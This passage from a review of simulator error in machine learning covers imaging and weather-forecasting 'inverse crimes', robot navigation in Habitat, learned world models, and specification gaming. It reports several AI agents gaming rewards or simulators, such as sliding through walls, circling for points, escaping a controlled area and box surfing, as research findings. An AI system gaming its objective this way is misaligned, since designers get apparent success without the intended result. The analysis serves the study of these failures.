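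Kaipio and Somersalo (2007), in *Statistical inverse problems*, offer a different remedy for the errors that arise when a computer replaces a continuous problem with a finite grid. They estimate the statistics of these errors and include them in the problem's overall error model. One way to estimate them is to run a detailed model and a coarse one on many plausible objects and record how their results differ. The uncertainty in the answer then accounts for the coarse model's errors, except those that the detailed model shares.

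Some conclusions are safe even when training and test data come from the same model. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its experiments arguably commit the inverse crime, because the researchers used the same process to blur the training and test images. They argue that they only wanted to compare loss functions, the error measures that guide a network's training, with everything else equal. When they varied the blur at test time, the relationship between the loss functions held. This supports the comparison for the blurs they tried, but it doesn't show that the absolute quality scores are reliable.

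Magnetic resonance imaging offers a closer parallel to robot training, because learning algorithms are also trained and scored on data with the same hidden fault. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) studied algorithms that reconstruct images from incomplete scans. These algorithms ideally need raw scanner data, which are scarce, so researchers often download finished images and calculate artificial raw data from them. Scanner software or file compression has usually already altered those images.

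Shimron and colleagues took raw knee scans, processed them to different degrees, and trained and tested three kinds of algorithm on each version. Zero padding, a common step, enlarges the image by adding zeros around the raw data. At a setting that many commercial scanners use by default, it cut the measured error by 26% to 42%. In one example, standard JPEG compression cut a neural network's measured error by 30%, although the network's reconstructions looked much the same. The reference images had gone through the same processing as the training data, so comparing against them could not reveal the effects of that processing. Across the experiments, the artificial improvement reached 48%. Algorithms trained on processed data also gave worse images when the researchers applied them to unprocessed data.

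### Identical twins in weather forecasting

Weather agencies use observing system simulation experiments to test whether a proposed satellite would improve forecasts. In these experiments, a long run of a weather model, called the "nature run", stands in for the atmosphere. Researchers calculate what existing instruments and the proposed one would measure in this simulated atmosphere, feed those measurements into a forecasting system, and score its forecasts against the nature run.

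Masutani, Schlatter and colleagues recount in *Observing System Simulation Experiments* that early experiments used the same model to simulate the atmosphere and to make the forecasts. In such an "identical twin" experiment, the forecasting model has no faults relative to the simulated atmosphere. Its only source of forecast error is slightly wrong starting conditions, so its forecasts look too good.

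Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, tested NASA's GEOS-5 forecasting model against a nature run from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and against one that GEOS-5 had generated itself. The system gained about two days of forecast skill outside the tropics, and more than three days within them, when it was tested against its own model. Its five-day forecasts outside the tropics were then roughly as good as its three-day forecasts against the European model. The two tests used observing networks from different years, which Privé and Errico did not expect to matter much. The comparison also measures the difference between two models, neither of which is the real atmosphere.

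Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison for ocean forecasting in the Gulf of Mexico in *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*. They fed simulated satellite measurements of sea surface height and temperature into an ocean model and recorded how much its errors fell. The measurements came from a "true" ocean simulated by either the same model or a different one.

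| Quantity | Error reduction, same model | Error reduction, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |
| Current velocity | 46% | 25% |

The shared model also distorted the comparison between instruments. Measurements at depth added much less in the identical-twin experiment, because the surface data had already corrected most of the deep water. An agency that relied on this result would spend too little on instruments that measure below the surface.

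The identical twin had passed a recommended realism check. Its error in sea surface height grew by 0.040 centimetres a day, very close to the 0.042 that Yu and colleagues found when they compared the model with real satellite data. In the different-model experiment the error grew by 0.048 centimetres a day, so the identical twin, though misleading, looked slightly more realistic on this check.

One early remedy was the "fraternal twin" experiment, which uses two models that differ from each other, but less than a forecasting model differs from the real atmosphere. Masutani and colleagues say that this reduces the problem without removing it, and describe a stricter arrangement in which one forecasting centre produces the nature run and another runs the experiments. Hoffman and Atlas (2016), in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, recommend that the two models differ about as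 much as an operational forecasting model differs from the real atmosphere. They also require that instruments already in use improve the simulated forecasts about as much as they improve real ones. The equivalent for the parcel arm would be to check whether policies with a known record on the real shelf get similar scores in the simulator.

In a related warning, Hoffman and Atlas write in *The OSSE checklist* that forecasting systems can converge too easily on a nature run that is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a model with real observations. Reanalyses are also the usual training data for AI weather models. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested four such models by repeatedly replacing their predicted temperatures with values from the reanalysis each had been trained on and checking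 whether their winds improved. GraphCast's training data ended in 2017 and the test began in February 2023, so the test used new dates from the same source. They designed a cross-check with data from another reanalysis, to separate learned physics from familiarity with the data, but the paper does not report its results.

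## Experiments that scored the same policies inside and outside the simulator

To measure a policy's simulator error, researchers must also score the policy outside its training simulator. Several groups have done this, and in some cases the comparison led them to the fault that had inflated the score.

### Nine navigation policies and one real room

The 2019 Habitat Challenge was a contest for navigation policies, run entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a better score in the contest's simulator, Habitat, meant better performance on a robot. In the task, a robot starts in an unfamiliar place and has to reach a goal whose distance and direction it receives. At each step the policy turns the robot 30 degrees left or right, drives it 25 centimetres forward, or stops. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 20 centimetres of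 the goal.

The researchers trained nine policies in Habitat on scans of 72 buildings, each for 500 million steps. Some policies used a depth camera, some a colour camera, and some a depth image that another network estimated from the colour image. The researchers then set up cardboard boxes in a laboratory room in three different arrangements, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each policy drove the same five routes three times per arrangement in both the simulated room and the real one, for 405 runs in each and 810 in total. The real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours altogether, with a person watching, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

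To score the real runs, the experimenters tracked the robot's position with a laser scanner mounted on it. Checks with a tape measure put the average error at about 7 centimetres, small enough to judge a 20-centimetre target.

Kadian and colleagues recorded the success rate and a measure of path efficiency called SPL. A failed run has an SPL of 0. A successful run has an SPL equal to the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took, up to a maximum of 1. To compare simulation with reality, they calculated the correlation between the two across policies. If policy i scores sᵢ in the simulator and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, the correlation is

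Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² ]

A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The correlation stays the same if a simulator overrates every policy by an equal amount, so a high value supports using the simulator to compare policies, but not treating any single score as accurate.

With the contest's settings, the correlation was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Eight of the nine policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. As with the parcel arm's two policies, the simulated success rates were too similar to be much use for ranking the nine. Ranking by SPL, which accounts for path efficiency, was more accurate, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

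### Sliding along walls

The poor match prompted the researchers to look for a cause, and they found that policies were exploiting the way Habitat handles collisions.

Suppose the robot is touching a wall at an angle and the policy commands another 25 centimetres forward. A real robot's bump sensors make it stop on contact, but in Habitat the robot slides along the wall and ends the step further on. The scoring code then measures the straight line between the old and new positions. Where the wall bends, that line can pass through it, and the recorded path is then shorter than any route a real robot could drive. So the policy makes progress where a real robot would be stuck, and its path efficiency may improve too. By repeating the move, it can cut corners through solid obstacles.

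Many simulators and game engines include sliding because it gives human players smooth control. Kadian and colleagues modified Habitat so that the virtual robot stops on contact, and ran the same nine policies again without retraining them. The correlation rose to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5. Here are the SPL scores for six of the nine policies in the laboratory room:

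| Input to the policy | Motor noise in training | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Full | Off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth camera | Half | Off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera | Full | Off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour camera | None | On | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Estimated depth | None | On | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
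| Estimated depth | Half | Off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The nine policies had an average real score of 0.57. The simulator gave them an average of 0.67 with sliding, which was 0.10 too high, and 0.52 without it, which was 0.05 too low. In the second and third rows, the colour-camera policy scored higher than the depth-camera policy in the simulator with sliding on, 0.69 to 0.64, but clearly lower on the robot, 0.44 to 0.59. With sliding off, the simulator predicted both robot scores almost exactly.

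Under the contest settings, the policy that performed best on the robot also ranked first in simulation, though only by 0.01. The simulator also had errors other than sliding. The policy in the last row did much better on the robot than in either version of the simulation, and Kadian and colleagues do not explain why.

Six of the nine policies had trained with sliding switched off, so they could not have learned to exploit it. Most of them still scored higher with sliding on, because the virtual robot slides whenever it hits a wall, regardless of what the policy has learned. The three policies that had trained with sliding seem to have depended on it more. On a standard set of test routes through scanned buildings, switching it off lowered their SPL by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the other six. This fits the idea that they had learned to exploit sliding, but they had also trained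 without motor noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding.

At least one of the policies had learned more than sliding. With sliding off, it reached an SPL of 0.59 on the standard routes using only a depth camera. The researchers also wrote a program that headed straight for the goal and followed any wall in its way, and it reached 0.46 on the same routes, even with a full map.

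### How far to trust the improved correlation

Kadian and colleagues found the better settings by testing eleven levels of motor noise, both with sliding on and with sliding off. The correlation was highest with no sliding and no noise. The contest had also used no noise, so the rise in correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 comes entirely from turning sliding off.

But they chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room for which they report the result. The best of 22 correlations is probably somewhat too high, for the same reason that the best of many simulated scores is. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only nine policies. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Both correlations use the same policies and the same real runs, so the improvement is more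 credible than the overlapping intervals suggest. Testing new policies in another building would be a much better check.

The search selected zero noise, which is a further reason for caution because real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model did not match the robot, so the search may have selected the setting that did the least harm in this room rather than one that describes the robot well.

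The case against sliding doesn't depend on the exact correlation, because a robot that stops on contact obviously can't slide. Still, it took 40.5 hours of driving a real robot to draw attention to the problem. Testing in more simulated buildings would not have done so, since the simulator allows sliding there too.

### A learned game in which the monsters stopped shooting

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported a much larger gap. They trained a policy inside a neural network that imitated a video game, then had the policy play the real game. The real game is also a computer program, so the experiment tested a move out of the training simulator, but not onto a physical robot.

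In the game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. Together they formed a playable imitation of the game. An evolutionary method then searched for a controller with 1,088 parameters that survived as long as possible in the imitation.

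The prediction network outputs a probability distribution over what happens next, and the program draws the next moment from it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the program nearly always picks something close to the most likely outcome, while at a high one, fireballs become erratic and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games each:

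| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The figures after the ± sign give the spread. Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controller that scored a nearly perfect 2086 in the learned game had learned nothing useful for the real one. The controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the learned one, and beat the previous best score of 820 on a public leaderboard.

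Anyone who chose a controller by its score in the learned game would have picked the one trained at temperature 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. The researchers had to test the controllers in the real game to find that 1.15 worked best. Because they identified the best controller by its real-game score, that score of 1092 may be slightly inflated. The spreads do not measure how much the result would change if the researchers trained another controller at the same temperature.

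Two different faults in the learned game could raise the score. One occurred at a temperature of 0.10, where the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The network treats "a fireball appears" and "nothing happens" as separate possible outcomes, and at that temperature sampling never switched from "nothing happens" to "a fireball appears". Every policy then survives to the end, so the simulated score is nearly the same for every policy and the search cannot use it to find better ones. One would therefore expect a real score close to that of random play.

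The other fault appeared only when the policy moved in a particular way. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw a policy whose movements stopped the monsters from firing during some games. If a fireball began to form, the movements made it vanish. This is a simulator exploit in the full sense, because the search had found specific behaviour that triggered the network's errors. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber liken this to letting a player see the game engine's memory, which makes such tricks easier to find.

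They do not report how often fireballs vanished, or at what temperature. The gap of almost 1,900 steps at temperature 0.10 is therefore mainly evidence of a world without fireballs, and only weak evidence of how much a policy can gain by extinguishing them. Running a random policy inside the learned game would help to separate these explanations. A random policy would rarely make the movements that extinguish fireballs, so if it also survived for 2,100 steps, the game must lack fireballs whichever policy is playing. The published results do not include this check.

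For harder tasks, the researchers suggested a cycle in which the trained policy plays in the real environment, the world model learns from the new recordings, and the policy trains again in the improved model. They did not need the cycle for this game, but research groups now use it for robots.

### Robot policies trained inside video models

The two networks that imitated the game had about six million parameters in total. Video generators with billions of parameters can now imitate a camera's view of a robot at work. These video world models take a few recent camera frames and the robot's next commands, and generate the frames that should follow. Researchers use them to improve vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. A VLA first learns from demonstrations, then practises in runs that the video model generates,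 known as imagined rollouts. A learned component judges whether each imagined run succeeded, so the scoring can be wrong as well as the physics.

Several groups published versions of this method in 2026. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues) used reinforcement learning inside a video model with five billion parameters. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) built on *WoVR* and added a network that estimates how unreliable each generated clip is. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) used a video model that predicts the reward together with the frames. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues) used a simpler method that generated 500 imagined runs per task, kept those that a separate model judged successful, and trained the policy to imitate them along with its successful real runs.

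All of these groups tested their policies on physical robots, and in every case the average success rate went up:

| Method and robot | Real runs per policy | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm, three tasks | 90 | 51% | 80% |
| WoVR, AgileX Piper arm, three tasks | 90 | 16% | 29% |
| HaWMPO, G1 robot, two tasks | 40 | 68% | 80% |
| World-VLA-Loop, Franka arm, two tasks | 60 | 20% | 52% |

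Guo and colleagues report a gain of 39 percentage points over their starting policy on five kinds of task, including scooping nuts into a bowl and drawing a circle. They attribute 11.6 points to the imagined runs.

The gains for WoVR on the Franka arm and for World-VLA-Loop are far too large to be due to chance. The HaWMPO result was 32 successes instead of 27 in 40 runs, about 1.3 standard errors, and Chen and colleagues call it preliminary.

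A policy can evidently learn real skills in an imperfect world model. But these figures compare policies only on the robot, so they do not measure any policy's simulator error. A policy whose real success rate rises from 51% to 80% might have scored 82% or 100% in the world model.

Liu and colleagues plotted imagined scores for their two physical tasks, but labeled the curves "real-world", which is easy to misread. They explain in the text that the policies earned these scores inside the world model. Only the final results, reported in a separate table, were measured on the robot.

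### Whether the gap grows during training

Jiang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. During training, they compared the success rate in the world model with the success rate in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. They call LIBERO the real environment because the world model imitates it, although LIBERO is itself a physics simulator. Before they retrained the world model, success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, as one would expect if the search was increasingly finding the model's errors. They show the gap in learning curves but don't state how large it became.

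They give two reasons for the growing mismatch. The video model builds each new clip on frames it generated earlier, so small mistakes accumulate over a long run. And as the policy improves, it behaves less like the policy whose recordings trained the model.

To shorten the chain of predictions, they started some imagined runs near the point where the earlier policy tended to fail, instead of at the beginning. Without these later starts, the average success rate on two groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

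*HaWMPO* also warns that policies may exploit a world model's biases, and cites WoVR as evidence. Chen and colleagues do not measure this, since they don't compare imagined and actual success rates. The one hint in their results is that, without the reliability network, success on the LIBERO tasks that involve different objects rose from 50.4% after 80 training steps to 54.2% after 120, then fell to 49.6% after 200. Over-training on the model's errors could explain the fall, but so could chance. On the other two groups of tasks, success kept rising.

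With the reliability network, a clip that looks unreliable earns less reward. If R is the original reward, H the estimated unreliability between 0 and 1, and α a chosen strength, the policy receives

(1 − αH) × R

Chen and colleagues compared the network's estimates with human judgements of 50 generated clips, 18 of which showed events that did not match what the commands should have caused. When a faulty clip was paired at random with a sound one, the network rated the faulty clip as less reliable about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality ranked the faulty clip lower only 31% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A clip can look sharp and still show the wrong outcome, so engineers who check imagined runs by eye can't rely on how realistic they look.

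The penalty helped most on tasks that varied the layout, raising final success from 69.2% to 77.2%. On tasks that varied the goal, the same penalty lowered success from 64.0% to 61.6%, but a stronger one raised it to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues measured this by testing the finished policies in LIBERO, so even this safeguard needed tuning outside the world model.

Liu and colleagues report an exploit in a task where a physical robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy tended to move the gripper in front of the cube, where it could not push it properly. They call this reward hacking and trace it to the world model, which had not captured the fine spatial details of that movement. They show only example runs, so it is unclear how often this happened or how much it added to the imagined score.

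They had tested the world model beforehand by feeding it recorded commands and checking whether it predicted the right outcome. Its reward prediction was right in 78% of 50 cases for the cube task, compared with 94% for the other physical task, placing a cup on a plate. The exploit therefore appeared in the task where the model's reward predictions were less accurate. However, the test covered only recorded behaviour, not the movements the policy later found during training.

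### What retraining on new runs changes

If the world model is inaccurate where the policy has moved away from the old recordings, new recordings of the current policy should help more than extra recordings of the old one. Jiang and colleagues tested this on two groups of LIBERO tasks. The starting policy succeeded in 50.0% of runs. Training it in a world model built from 1,500 recordings of its runs raised success to 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the starting policy to the world model's data raised success only to 77.5%. When the additional 1,000 recordings came from the improved policy instead, success reached 82.5%.

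The last two figures are based on the same number of recordings, so the five-point difference comes from whose behaviour the recordings show. After the retraining, the imagined success rate also moved closer to the success rate in LIBERO. The original world model still accounts for most of the gain over the starting policy.

Guo and colleagues measured the change in the model's errors on a physical robot. They took 50 short recordings in which the robot handled an object, 30 of which ended in success and 20 in failure. They then fed the recorded commands to two versions of the world model and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones:

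| World model's training data for these tasks | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own runs | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

The first model's training data included hardly any failures of these tasks, and the model predicted success in more than half of the clips that really ended in failure. Overall, it predicted success in 39 of the 50 clips, or 78%, when the real rate was 60%. The second model predicted success in 27, or 54%, a slight underestimate.

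For a method that learns from imagined successes, the share of those successes that are false matters more than overall accuracy. Of the first model's 39 predicted successes, 11 (28%) were really failures, compared with 1 of 27 (about 4%) for the second model. If a policy imitated the first model's predicted successes, more than a quarter of the movements it copied would fail on the robot. These figures come from short clips of recorded behaviour, and errors could be more frequent in complete imagined runs.

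World-VLA-Loop also depends heavily on examples of failure. Its training data include many near misses, such as a gripper that closes just beside the cup. Without them, the share of generated videos that showed the right outcome fell from 90% to 54% on a physical task. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has little chance to learn how small an error can spoil a grasp.

Liu and colleagues then took their system through two full rounds on the robot. After the first, they recorded the new policy's real successes and failures and trained the world model again with these runs included. The success rates, each from 30 physical runs, were as follows:

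| Stage | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After the first round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After the second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

Both rounds of policy training began from the same starting policy, so the second policy did better without building on the first one's training. This suggests that the retrained world model was better for training. In the example runs, the policy also stopped moving in front of the cube and pushed it more precisely. However, the second round added only four successes in 30 for each task, or about 1.5 standard errors for the two tasks combined. The improvement over the starting policy is clear, but how much of it came from retraining the world model is still uncertain.

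## How simulator exploits relate to specification gaming

Liu and colleagues' policy moved the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it. They called this reward hacking, although they traced it to an error in the world model. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means satisfying the stated objective without achieving what the designer wanted. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising cases from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any effective but unintended way of earning reward. They separate faults in the reward from faults in the environment, which for a robot in training is mainly the simulated physics. A search finds both kinds of fault because exploiting either one raises the score, but they show up in different tests.

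### Faults in the reward and faults in the physics

Write J(R, T) for a policy's expected return under scoring rule R in a world with physics T. Training maximizes J(R̂, T̂), where R̂ is the rule the engineers wrote and T̂ is the simulator's physics. What they want is a high J(R\*, T\*), where T\* is the real world and R\* is the rule they would have written if they had thought of everything. The difference between the two splits into a physics part and a reward part:

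J(R̂, T̂) − J(R\*, T\*) = physics part + reward part

physics part = J(R̂, T̂) − J(R̂, T\*)

reward part = J(R̂, T\*) − J(R\*, T\*)

The parcel arm's pressing policy has a physics part of 0.35, because it scores 95% in the simulator and 60% on the real shelf under the same rule. Now suppose another policy inserts parcels with their labels facing the back, because they go in more easily that way, and the scoring rule ignores labels. This policy places 95% of parcels both in the simulator and on the real shelf. Its physics part is zero, and so is its simulator error e(π) if the engineers score the real trials by the same rule. The warehouse still can't use the policy, because nobody can scan labels that face the back.

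Specification gaming can therefore occur without a simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, directly on a physical circuit board. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was unstable. The circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which happened to be steady enough during the two milliseconds that the scoring rule sampled. Because the circuit ran on real hardware, the only flaw it exploited was in the scoring rule.

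Habitat's sliding involved faults in both the physics and the reward: the virtual robot slid where a real one would stop, and the efficiency score counted each slide as a straight line. The formula above attributes the whole effect to physics, because measuring straight lines is harmless when robots don't slide. Correcting the distance measure first would attribute part of the excess score to the reward instead. Correcting only the distance measure would still have left the policy moving through places where a real robot gets stuck, but stopping the virtual robot on contact removed both problems.

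Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary is fuzzy and sort some cases by how the researchers repaired them. In an early version of OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers added boundaries to the environment and a penalty to the reward. The penalty was a reward of −10 for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square, according to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019).

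### What an observer can see

When the physics is right, the simulator shows what a badly rewarded policy does. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, a policy trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Anyone who knows that the point of a race is to finish can see the fault. Similarly, a recording of the parcel arm would show the labels facing the wrong way.

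A physics fault can be harder to notice because it changes how the simulated world responds, so the policy appears in simulation to do what the designer asked. In a recording of the pressing policy, the parcel ends up in its compartment, just as it does with the policy that squares parcels up.

There are exceptions in both directions. In one experiment, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand from a single camera and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The fault was in the reward, which came from the people's judgements, but they couldn't see it from that camera angle. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

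Some physics faults produce behaviour that is hard to mistake for success. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. His simulator computed motion in small time steps with a simple method whose errors grew when body parts moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and gained enough energy from these errors to shoot through the water. Other creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

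### How people noticed physics exploits

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software set the pressure on two drums attached to a braking cable, and the simulator penalized high forces on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The solutions created a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

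A score can also rise at a believable pace, as it did when researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The team thought training was going to plan until they looked at the behaviour and saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and won the battles for them. The fault was in the software around the game rather than in its physics, but it still gave genuine simulated victories to a policy that had not learned to fight. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving, the case would count as a reward fault.

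In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, seekers earned reward for keeping hiders in view, and hiders for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and to lock away the ramps that seekers used to climb in. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker holding the box beneath it could move both itself and the box. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

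Box surfing is easy to recognize in a replay but much less obvious in the game statistics. The researchers tracked how far boxes and ramps moved during each game, and box movement rose only slightly when surfing began. They also note that a new skill does not necessarily show up in a team's reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes to prevent surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often had too little time to lock them all.

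Sometimes only an expert can recognize an exploit. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their well-tested energy model to score the candidates in a search. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists objected that this broke the laws of physics, and the programmers asked why the model allowed it. After a repair, the search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

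Odd behaviour alone doesn't prove an exploit. In another experiment, researchers searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk with each foot on the ground for a given share of the time. They thought 0% for all six feet was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate but unexpected solution.

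These collections can't show how common physics exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, favouring the best stories, and nobody could submit an exploit they hadn't noticed. The collected cases tend to involve impossible speeds, perfect scores or visibly strange movements. A policy like the parcel arm's, with a 95% success rate and an ordinary-looking push, would be much less likely to be included.

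### Value inversions

Researchers have also asked when a faulty reward or simulator can mislead a search at all. The answer to both questions rests on a value inversion, a pair of policies that two ways of scoring rank in opposite orders. For policies π and π′ and expected returns J₁ and J₂, this means

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

Both inequalities are strict, so the parcel arm's two policies, which tie at 95% in the simulator, do not form an inversion. They would if the pressing policy reached 96%. The Habitat experiments included a measured inversion, in which a colour-camera policy ranked above a depth-camera policy in the simulator with sliding, but the depth-camera policy did clearly better on the robot.

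Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to faulty rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains an inversion between them. In their example, a robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no inversion exists, because leaving out the kitchen can at most turn a preference into a tie or a tie into a preference.

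That second reward is safe only as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also choose rooms at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, one time in ten, earns 0.1 from the reward and is worth 0.1 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen earns nothing from the reward and is worth 1. The worse policy now earns the higher reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general once the set of policies is rich enough.

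*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks the same question about physics. The reward is the same in both worlds, but the true world and the model differ in their transition probabilities, the chances of reaching each next state after each action. The two are exploitable if some pair of policies forms an inversion between them. The main theorem has these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, with at least two to choose from. The discount factor γ is below 1.
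- The set of policies contains an open subset. This means that it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities.
- Neither world is trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy the same expected return.
- The worlds are not equivalent, meaning that they do not rank every pair of policies in the same way.

Under these conditions, the set of policies always contains a value inversion. The proof compares the gradients of the two expected returns. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other, which gives an inversion. If they point the same way throughout the open subset, they do so for all policies, because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Such functions can't agree in this way in one region and disagree elsewhere.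 The worlds would then be equivalent, which the conditions exclude.

Discarding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best return. It also holds for the set of all policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. But the theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open subset. A neural network with fewer adjustable parameters than there are independent action probabilities can't produce every small change to a policy, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to robots with continuous positions and speeds. Inversions may well exist in both cases, but this proof doesn't establish them.

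The theorem also sets no minimum size for the differences between policies. Its proof uses arbitrarily small steps, so the scores of the policies it constructs may differ by only a millionth of a point in both the simulator and the real world, which is too little to matter in practice.

### Turning a physics fault into a reward fault

Every case of model exploitation can be recast as a case of reward hacking in the real world. The construction uses visit counts. For a policy π, let F_π(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in state s in the real world, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then the sum, over all states and actions, of reward times visit count:

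J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a)

Let π be the policy that is better in reality and π′ the one that the simulator prefers. Now define a new reward R′ = F_π′ − F_π. It pays the robot for whatever π′ does more often and charges it for whatever π does more often. Under this reward, π′ beats π by

Σ [F_π′(s, a) − F_π(s, a)]²

which is positive, since two policies with different returns can't have identical visit counts. The true reward prefers π and the new one prefers π′, so the two rewards are hackable. For the parcel arm, R′ would pay for pressing on the real shelf and charge for squaring parcels up.

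The new reward reproduces the simulator's incorrect ranking of one pair of policies, but it may rank all the others differently. The result therefore doesn't mean that a simulator with bad contact physics is equivalent to some faulty reward, or that engineers can fix the simulator by editing the reward.

The reverse construction isn't always possible. For example, a robot might have two buttons, with a true reward of 1 for each press of the left button and a mistaken reward of 1 for each press of the right one. One policy always presses left and the other always presses right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true reward gives the left policy a return of 10 and the right policy 0, and the mistaken reward gives the opposite, so the rewards are hackable. But no error in the physics could make the true reward higher for the right policy, because that reward depends only on which button the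 robot presses and not on what happens next. A perfect simulator would therefore not prevent reward faults of this kind.

The two problems also differ mathematically. If only the reward changes, the visit counts stay the same and the return changes in proportion, so Skalse and colleagues could use linear algebra. A change in the physics alters the visit counts, so the proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* needed the argument about gradients. That argument also yields the earlier theorem about rewards.

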